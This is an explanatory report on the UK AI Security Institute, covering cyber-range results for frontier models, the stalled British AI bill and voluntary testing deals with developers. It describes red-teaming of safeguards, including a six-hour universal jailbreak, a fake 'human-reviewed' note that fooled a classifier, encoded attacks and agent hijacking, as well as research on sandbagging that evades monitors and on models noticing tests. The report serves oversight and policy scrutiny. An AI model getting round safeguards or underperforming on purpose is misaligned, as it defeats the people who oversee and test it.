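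The developer has the most use for the institute's findings, and may hear them first. When the institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its specialists took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its defences several times, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The institute could not verify how well the final defences worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's own assessment of the changes. To check them independently, the institute would need a second round of access after the fix, with the configuration that customers get.

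The institute decides case by case how much to tell the public. The Trends Report does not name any models or companies in its test results, so readers cannot find out which leading system's defences fell in ten minutes. The 2026 results do name the models, but the institute may publish them after the launch. In November it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and it published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model came out.

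### The cyber ranges of 2026

The clearest series of results comes from the cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first look to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. No model had finished it before April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

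A second range, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come earlier in the range. AISI pointed out that the failure was therefore not evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

| Results published | Model | Cyber range | Attempts solved |
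|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
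| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two equally good models could easily score three and six by luck. Solving Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is stronger evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better.

The December results come from Zero Energy, a harder range than the earlier two. Those were weakly defended, and their designers had left a way in for the models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network that had been through a security design review. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and expected it to last as a test. GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The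 Last Ones by July, The Decoder reported, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

### One result worked through

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline are for the fastest run, which cost $50.

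A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about one chance in twenty of succeeding in all twelve runs (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Twelve successes therefore don't prove a 100% success rate, but it is reasonable to conclude that the true rate on this network is at least three in four. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which supports that conclusion. An unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth run, so excluding that run does not inflate its success rate.

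Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions under which the model succeeded. The testers had mistakenly set up the range so that the models could reach more of the internal systems at the start than intended. The models had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence of an ability to move through a network than of an ability to break into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately.

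The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, so the result doesn't show whether the model could avoid being noticed and shut out. The range was also smaller than most company networks, with no real users or cloud systems, so the model had less to search through and fewer weak points to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests run with the cyber safeguards off. It warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on.

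Together, the results support the claim that in November 2026 OpenAI had a model that could usually take over a small, carefully secured but unmonitored network in less than a day and for less than $200, with its cyber safeguards off and a foothold inside the network. This is a large advance on April, when the best model tested took over a much easier network three times in ten. The results are also a useful check on OpenAI's own rating of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had put in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. One criterion for that category is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported the rating.

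People had spent five months building the network on the range, and the model spent five hours attacking it. Some press coverage compared the two times, but the comparison is unsupported because the tasks were different.

### The limits of the tests

The institute had GPT-6.2 Astra for this test from 10 to 13 November. A typical run took over 15 hours, so only about six would fit into four days one after another, and the testers had to run several at once to reach twelve. They had little time to study the early attempts, improve the scaffold and try again, though two weeks of such work had clearly helped an earlier model. Thesis9 reports that the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

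Short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is, because testers with little time find fewer of its capabilities and fewer ways around its safeguards. A legal duty that guaranteed access but set no minimum testing period would not change this.

The model that the institute tests may differ from the one that people end up using. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-deployment version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the launched version had tighter safeguards on risky cyber requests, so the public version was probably safer. By contrast, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved a range that the earlier one could not. A single test before launch cannot cover such changes, because developers can update a model at any time after release and outsiders can build better scaffolds for it. On one public software test in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the leading model's success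 rate by almost 40%.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Researchers have shown that models told to sandbag on dangerous tasks can do so subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. It is harder to establish whether any would do it unprompted. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for written reasoning about sandbagging and found none, although in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search could not detect models that sandbagged without writing down their reasoning.

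It is also difficult to hide from a model that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an agent into a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to disguise where it was. The agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. This matters a great deal for tests of behaviour, because good behaviour is evidence of safety only if the model would behave the same way when it did not think anyone was checking. It matters less for cyber ranges, since a model cannot fake a break-in it is unable to carry out.

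Risk depends not only on a model's ability but also on who can use it, what they want and how well their targets are defended, so even a perfect measurement of ability would not measure risk. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND, an American research organisation, points out that tests of attack alone leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. It nevertheless found that challenges which had defeated most novices with the chatbots of August 2025 were now within their reach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results without waiting for a full estimate of the risk, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which was addressed to all organisations.

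OpenAI controls who can use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions, but that control may soon matter little. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, and said it was uncertain whether the gap would change. If it stays the same, a model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in November will be free to download by the middle of 2027, and anyone will be able to remove its safeguards.

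## July 2024 to May 2026: the promised law that did not arrive

The institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and only a law could have entitled it to more. Labour won the July 2024 general election promising to legislate on the developers of such models. By May 2026 the government's programme no longer included that promise, but no minister had announced that the government had dropped it.

### What Labour promised

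Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had outlined the plan in opposition. In February 2024 he said that Labour would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. He also said that Labour would put the institute on "a statutory footing" and make the leading laboratories release their safety data, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported the day after the election. A company could have complied with such a code by sending officials the results of its own tests, and the institute would still have needed the company's permission to run different ones.

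Labour's manifesto of June 2024 was firmer about the form of the law but vaguer about its content. LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported that the party promised "binding regulation" on the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise did not specify what those companies would have to do.

In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), two weeks after taking office, the UK government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on people developing the most powerful AI models. It made firmer commitments elsewhere in the speech, writing that it "will legislate" for a new deal for workers and "will introduce" an English Devolution Bill. Unlike the AI commitment, both had named bills. Coulter, in *Britain’s new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, counted more than 35 bills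 in the programme and reported that the government had not proposed a specific AI law. Bird & Bird's lawyers found no details of the future law in the background briefing notes either.

In November 2024, Kyle said he would legislate within the next year. According to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, one of the bill's main aims was to make companies keep to their voluntary agreements to submit frontier models for government testing before deployment. This would have created a real duty to cooperate, but drafting it would have been harder than it sounds. The chair's statement from Bletchley Park left the timing and length of tests open, so Parliament would have had to write those terms itself rather than simply make the existing agreement binding.

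### The two pledges of January 2025

On 10 January 2025 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply to its May 2024 report, which had asked ministers to name uncooperative developers. The government named none. It answered that the institute was working with several developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive, according to *Governance of AI*, a point-by-point summary by the lawyer Whittaker. Michelle Donelan had told MPs much the same in April 2024, so the change of governing party made no difference to what Parliament could find out.

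Ministers did promise the committee legislation, saying they would shortly consult on a "highly targeted" law with "binding requirements" for the few companies developing the most advanced AI. They also said they would put the institute on a statutory footing, which would strengthen "its role leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers" and its part in international work on AI safety. Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, another law firm's summary, quotes both pledges and adds that the government was still working on access agreements with developers for testing before and after deployment. The negotiations Matt Clifford had described to MPs in November 2023 were therefore unfinished 14 months later.

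Three days after the reply, ministers responded to a plan for the AI industry that they had commissioned from Clifford. Their response, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), repeated both pledges in a single row of a long table. DSIT would consult on legislation to deal with "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models, and the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". The row's delivery date was spring 2025. This was ambiguous because the row also covered the institute's funding, but Whittaker took it to mean that the consultation would open that spring.

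The reply promised both binding rules and a stronger voluntary scheme. These could fit together if the law set a minimum, such as sharing safety data, and the institute kept negotiating for greater access, such as a version of the model without safeguards or the chance to fine-tune it. A developer might give that access more willingly to a research partner than to an enforcer. This is only an inference from the reply's wording, because the consultation that would have contained the details never opened. In June 2026 a Labour peer, Baroness Alexander, was still asking ministers when it would.

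Even if an Act had left the institute to ask companies for access to their models, it could have helped, mainly by making the institute permanent. That would have had some value to companies trusting it with unreleased models. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said that a future government with different views on AI could repurpose the institute or shut it down overnight. He added that a statutory footing would signal to other countries that Britain's commitment to AI safety was permanent (Hansard, 2026).

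### A new name and a narrower mission

In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, and he left bias to other DSIT programmes. His "always" is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 founding plan, which listed bias among the harms to study.

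The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse of AI, to do research jointly with the Home Office, and Kyle promised partnerships with the national security agencies and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute remained interested in whether people could keep control of AI. Kyle cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The change therefore moved the institute further from social harms but left its tests of dangerous capabilities much as they were.

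Kyle also wrote that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model, but access to a closed one has to come from its developer, and Kyle did not explain how the institute would test a closed model if the developer declined. He was writing six weeks after the January pledges but mentioned neither binding requirements nor a statutory body.

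### From a promise to silence

The government did not open a consultation in the spring of 2025. Observers had first expected the bill at the end of 2024. By March 2025 they did not expect it before the summer, "if at all", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). DSIT said in March that it was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course".

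On 8 July 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, gave a firmer answer when an MP asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing mandatory. She replied that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" and that this would deliver on the manifesto commitment. She did not say that the legislation would require testing, so it could still have required companies only to share data.

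By the autumn Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, and Kanishka Narayan was the minister answering for AI. On 28 October he replied to an MP who had asked for an assessment of how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. Narayan said that the institute tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and that AI capabilities were rising. He did not mention legislation or the manifesto. That omission would mean little by itself, because the first MP had asked about a decision and this one about its likely effects. But Narayan did not give the assessment either, and ministers' later answers were no more encouraging.

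Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that on 17 November a minister was unable to confirm the timing of any AI bill to the Lords. On 3 December Kendall told MPs that she did not expect an overarching bill in the next session of Parliament. She preferred specific laws on emerging problems, such as protecting children online, according to Hersey (2025), in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*. The trade magazine Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported this under the words "AI bill scrapped". When another MP asked about the bill's timetable in January 2026, Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", although Clark had done so six months earlier.

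The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 bills, but no AI bill. This time the speech did not even say that ministers would seek one, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026* noted. The nearest thing was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, while the government temporarily relaxed existing rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, complained in the June debate that the briefing notes also allowed for laws to be switched off permanently after a successful trial.

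Ministers were still willing to legislate on AI in some cases. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law two weeks before the speech, criminalised making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Parliament can therefore regulate a model itself, as well as what people do with it. But in that case the harm was specific, and no legitimate company was selling the product.

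The Guardian reported in September 2026 that ministers under Keir Starmer had explored compulsory pre-release testing before the work lapsed. By then, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, and *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that parts of the abolished technology department had nowhere to go. The Guardian's account fits Jackson's description of the bill from March 2025. It also means that the government had considered the main remedy for the institute's lack of power and let it drop. In Parliament, meanwhile, ministers had gone from promising legislation to declining to speculate about it.

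### Why the bill stalled

Ministers gave only one explanation in public, and only when pressed. At the end of the June debate, Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, why the government had changed its approach. She replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand their own sectors, so the government wanted to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use".

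This is a reasonable argument against giving one regulator charge of AI in everything from hospitals to banks, but it does not apply to the manifesto promise, which was about the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, had already told Lloyd that serious risks arise while companies are developing a model, before anyone uses it. In January 2025 the government had seen no conflict between the two kinds of rule, and told the committee that existing regulators should handle the uses of AI "beyond placing requirements on the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence models". By June 2026 Lloyd was giving the role of existing regulators as the reason for not placing those requirements.

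Others suspected that ministers were trying to please Washington. In February 2025 anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that the government was holding the bill back until at least the summer for the sake of relations with the Trump administration. The timing made the suspicion plausible. That month the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, and the institute changed its name. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk was why the bill had not appeared.

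Concern about Washington's reaction cannot be the whole explanation for the delay. The bill had already missed its first expected date, the end of 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and Clark repeated the promise five months after Vance's speech. By the June 2026 debate, Trump had himself set up a framework for the federal government to vet powerful new models before release. Peers disagreed about whether it was compulsory, but a British testing law would no longer have looked so hostile to American policy, and Lloyd still did not offer one.

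The dispute over copyright is a less obvious cause of the delay. In late 2024 the government opened a consultation on letting developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, which the creative industries fought hard. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put the AI bill back by at least a year so that a broader bill could cover copyright as well as safety. A narrow measure on a handful of developers would then have had to wait for AI companies and the creative industries to reach a settlement, and they were far from one. Only 3% of respondents supported the government's preferred option, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*. Ministers abandoned it in March 2026, saying there was "no consensus" and setting no timeline for a replacement, as Holyrood's *AI copyright opt-out scrapped as UK government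 seeks more time for reform* reported.

The King's Speech two months later covered neither subject. That sequence is good evidence that copyright delayed the bill. Peers would probably have tried to add copyright clauses to any AI bill, however narrow. Several raised copyright in the June debate, which was meant to be about regulation in general. But copyright does not explain why, after March 2026, ministers did not go back to the "highly targeted" law they had originally promised.

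Growth policy may explain why the law did not arrive. In December 2024, Kyle told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that DSIT was "directly an economic Department now" and that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion pledged at the government's investment summit was for AI (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). A year later, Kendall told the same committee that her "No. 1 priority is growth" and that her department needed an "even more relentless focus" on it (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). A week before Narayan's answer of October 2025, the government proposed an AI Growth Lab to try out AI products that regulation might otherwise hold back (Regulation Tomorrow, *AI Growth Lab*, 2025).

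Ministers wanted money and products from the companies that the law would have bound. They also had little to lose by postponing the bill, since the institute was getting models anyway and few voters would notice. But none of this proves that anyone traded the bill for investment. Labour wanted growth just as much in 2024, when it made the promise, and in January 2025 it was still saying that the bill would help the economy by providing "regulatory certainty".

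These causes probably operated at different times. Relations with Washington best explain the hesitation in early 2025, and copyright best explains the delay over the following year. Growth policy best explains why nobody started again with a smaller bill. The evidence for the first two explanations is mainly press reports based on unnamed sources, and the evidence for the third is ministers' stated priorities, so this account could change if the government's papers become public.

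### Lord Holmes's bill and other private attempts

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in March 2025, without waiting for ministers. Opening the June 2026 debate, he argued for a similar law, with a responsible AI officer in businesses, labels to protect creative work, more public involvement, and general principles such as transparency and accountability. His examples were job applicants whom software had rejected without their knowledge, benefit claimants, teachers and teenagers. Such a law would have covered AI throughout the economy but done little to help an institute get access to an unreleased model.

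Tarassenko's proposal addressed the institute's problem much more directly. His private member's bill would have made the institute an independent statutory body to assess advanced models before and after deployment and advise the government and Parliament. As he described it, the bill would have given the institute a statutory footing but no power of access, which was roughly what ministers had promised in January 2025. He could not introduce it because it missed out in the ballot, the draw the Lords holds at the start of a session to decide which members' bills go first.

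A peer's bill that succeeded in the ballot would still have had to pass the Lords and be taken up by an MP in the Commons. Private members' bills there normally share 13 Fridays in a session, and those from the Lords are considered after MPs' own. Opponents can defeat a bill by talking until the time runs out. If the session ends before a bill passes, it lapses and its sponsor has to start again, as Holmes did after the 2024 election. Ministers can prevent this by giving a bill government time, so in practice a private member's bill on AI needs the consent of the government, which has declined to introduce its own.

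Supporters of a law would also have to agree on what it should contain. Most of the peers who spoke in June wanted some kind of law, but they differed on its form. Harper wanted a short one giving duties to existing regulators, while Lord Thomas, a former judge, preferred a single regulator. Watson wanted binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission to study the moral and social questions first, like the Warnock committee on human embryology in the 1980s. Lord Young, also a Conservative, opposed a cross-sector regulator because he thought red tape would favour big companies over new ones. Because the peers disagreed, Lloyd could turn down all their proposals without opposing a united House.

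In September 2026 the government refused to support a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, thought the bill unlikely to become law, but reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on risks to national security.

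## 2025 to summer 2026: what companies shared and what came of it

While ministers put off the law, the institute kept getting models by agreement, and by July 2026 Kanishka Narayan was citing that record as a reason for caution about legislating. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the transcript of a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July, records him telling MPs that only Britain and the United States could test closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. He credited "state capacity", meaning the skill the government had built up in the institute, and said that anyone proposing a different system should judge it against that result.

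OpenAI and Anthropic have described months of close work with the institute's testers. Google gave the institute one of its main models only after releasing it. There is hardly any public record for several other large developers.

### More than 30 models

The government usually measures the institute's access by the number of models it has tested. Narayan put this at "over 30" in October 2025. He gave Parliament the same figure in April 2026, and DSIT (2026) repeated it in its annual report that July. The institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, so it must have tested at least 15 more over the following year. The official figure did not change after October 2025, although the institute kept publishing results for new models, so "over 30" is a minimum and probably out of date.

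The figure also combines different kinds of access. Narayan's October answer covered tests before and after deployment. The models behind the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report included open-source ones "where relevant", according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A model that a company shared months before launch with its safeguards off counts the same as one the institute downloaded after its public release. Neither of Narayan's answers gives the number of models tested before release or the number from each company.

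At the July hearing Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the institute had seen all the models or only some. Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but that for recent models the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a stronger claim than the count because it implies that the institute missed none of their recent core models, though it depends on which models he regarded as core.

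Maynard replied that some of the tests had been incomplete. He said the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because its testing window had been "compressed". Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, and offered to send the committee more detail. Both men could be right, since the institute could have tested the models without having time to finish.

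### OpenAI and Anthropic: deep access and repairs

The best evidence for voluntary access comes from two accounts that companies published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the institute's attempts to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent (which carries out tasks on a computer) in July and GPT-5 in August.

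OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, a version of the model with some refusals removed, and its internal rules on what counted as biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for such misuse, which helped them see why an attack had failed. OpenAI also switched off individual defences so the testers could attack one layer at a time, and built special configurations in response to their findings. The two teams met about once a week.

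This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws let malicious material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to close them. In response to other reports, OpenAI corrected how it enforced its policies or retrained the classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden content. The institute attacked again after each round of repairs. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

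The harm these repairs prevented is hard to estimate. The testers had inside information, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers may have found flaws that no criminal would have reached. OpenAI also tested its safeguards for more than 5,000 hours in other ways, which might have revealed some of the same flaws. But there is good evidence that the fixes worked, because the people who had broken the defences found them harder to break when they tried again.

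OpenAI reported that testers at the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a method for hijacking the agent. The attack succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker remote control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Before deploying Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. It supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on the system's design and known weaknesses. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close a failed attack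 had come. The teams were in touch every day during critical periods.

In one simple attack, the testers added a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and the classifier let it through. Anthropic patched that flaw. A more sophisticated jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges in an encoded form, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic credits the flaws to "government red-teamers" in general, so the British institute's share is unknown. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

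The access continued after these accounts appeared. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute published findings on the behaviour of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 even when a US government review restricted the model to selected American organisations, but later withheld the next version.

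In spring 2026 OpenAI again strengthened its safeguards after the institute broke them, this time on GPT-5.5. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" in its pre-deployment tests. It is less clear how much safer models have become as a result. The Trends Report recorded stronger defences against biological misuse but named no models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's findings contributed.

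In all these cases the developers repaired safeguards. No company is known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of the institute's findings. OpenAI described its biosecurity work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 of changes made before deployment but gave no example. A company could have postponed a launch by a week because of the findings without saying so. But ministers would have had strong reason to publicise a major delay or a cancellation, because it would have been their best evidence that testing without legal powers can stop a dangerous release.

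### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it beat rival models on industry tests by "meaningful margins". Google called the release "experimental" and published no safety report with it. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google said in a post that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

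On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the technology news site TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, which describes a model and its testing, when the model was ready for full release. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that critics thought the company had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit.

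The model card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them or saying whether the institute was one.

In July a parliamentarian asked the government whether Google had kept the promises it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *Google*, a written answer, that ministers expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with all the major developers. She welcomed a new safety framework from Google but did not answer the question. The institute, which was part of her department, would have known whether it had received the model before the launch.

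On 29 August PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its word. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

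The signatories relied mainly on the last of the eight Seoul commitments, under which companies would disclose "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in testing. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates.

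The signatories had complained that they could not find out whether the institute had taken part in testing Gemini 2.5. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", that its models underwent checks by the institute and others, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it to the public on 25 March.

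Google can reasonably defend itself on access, because the Seoul commitments, as quoted in the letter, call for input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", which leaves the choice of testers to the company. The case against Google on disclosure is much stronger. Because the disclosure commitment includes the words "if at all", Google could have complied by announcing that no government had tested the model before release. Instead it gave no clear account for five months, even when journalists asked. PauseAI drew a similar distinction in its background notes, accusing Google of violating only the spirit of one commitment by publishing late, but of explicitly violating another by not disclosing whether governments were involved.

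The letter did not mention an older promise, the Downing Street pledge of May 2023. If Time's account of that pledge is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest known breach, provided that an experimental release to hundreds of millions of people counts. A law requiring access "before deployment" would face the same dispute unless Parliament defined deployment.

Like Google, OpenAI and xAI fell behind on their safety reports. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the report 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a report for it by late August. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the campaign had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

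### The other developers

Microsoft was among the companies at the Bletchley Park testing session in 2023, but it did not announce its agreement with the institute until May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the two would research ways to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and study how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. The company also mentioned tests on its own frontier models but did not name a model or give a date.

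That month xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind signed testing agreements with CAISI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. There is no known British agreement with xAI or Meta. The institute's publications list includes no dedicated evaluation of any named model from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, though their models may be among the anonymous results in the Trends Report. The public therefore cannot tell whether a given developer refused access, cooperated quietly or was never asked.

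The institute can test Chinese open-weight models without an agreement. It included two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in its July 2026 comparison with closed models. It moved faster with a third, Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July, with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates and rated the model well below the best models at hacking. This doesn't show that Moonshot cooperated, because the testers may have used the public version. But it gave governments an assessment shortly before the release became irreversible.

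| Model | Access before release? | Length and depth | What was published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | Unknown | Google's statement that it shared the model |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Anthropic) | Yes | Length unknown; models with and without safeguards, design documents, classifier scores | Anthropic's summary of the flaws |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | About May to August 2025; prototypes, reduced refusals, monitors' reasoning | OpenAI's summary of the flaws and fixes |
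| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | Length unknown; tests of behaviour | The institute's findings |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Unclear | Length unknown; two versions | The institute's cyber results |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apparently | Length unknown; final safeguards not verified | The institute's cyber results |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Apparently | A "compressed" period, according to Maynard | Interim results, according to Maynard |
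| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese developers) | No | Weights open to anyone | The institute's cyber results |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | No, but before the weights were due | Preliminary cyber tests | Joint British and American results |
| Models from Meta, Microsoft and xAI | Unknown | Unknown | No dedicated evaluation of a named model |

### The written agreements

The government has published memoranda of understanding with the three companies that share the most. All three are voluntary and not legally binding.

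Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first memorandum in February 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue their research collaboration, through the institute, on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. The memorandum does not mention giving the institute models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is even looser, saying that the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, as well as joint work on safety research and safeguards.

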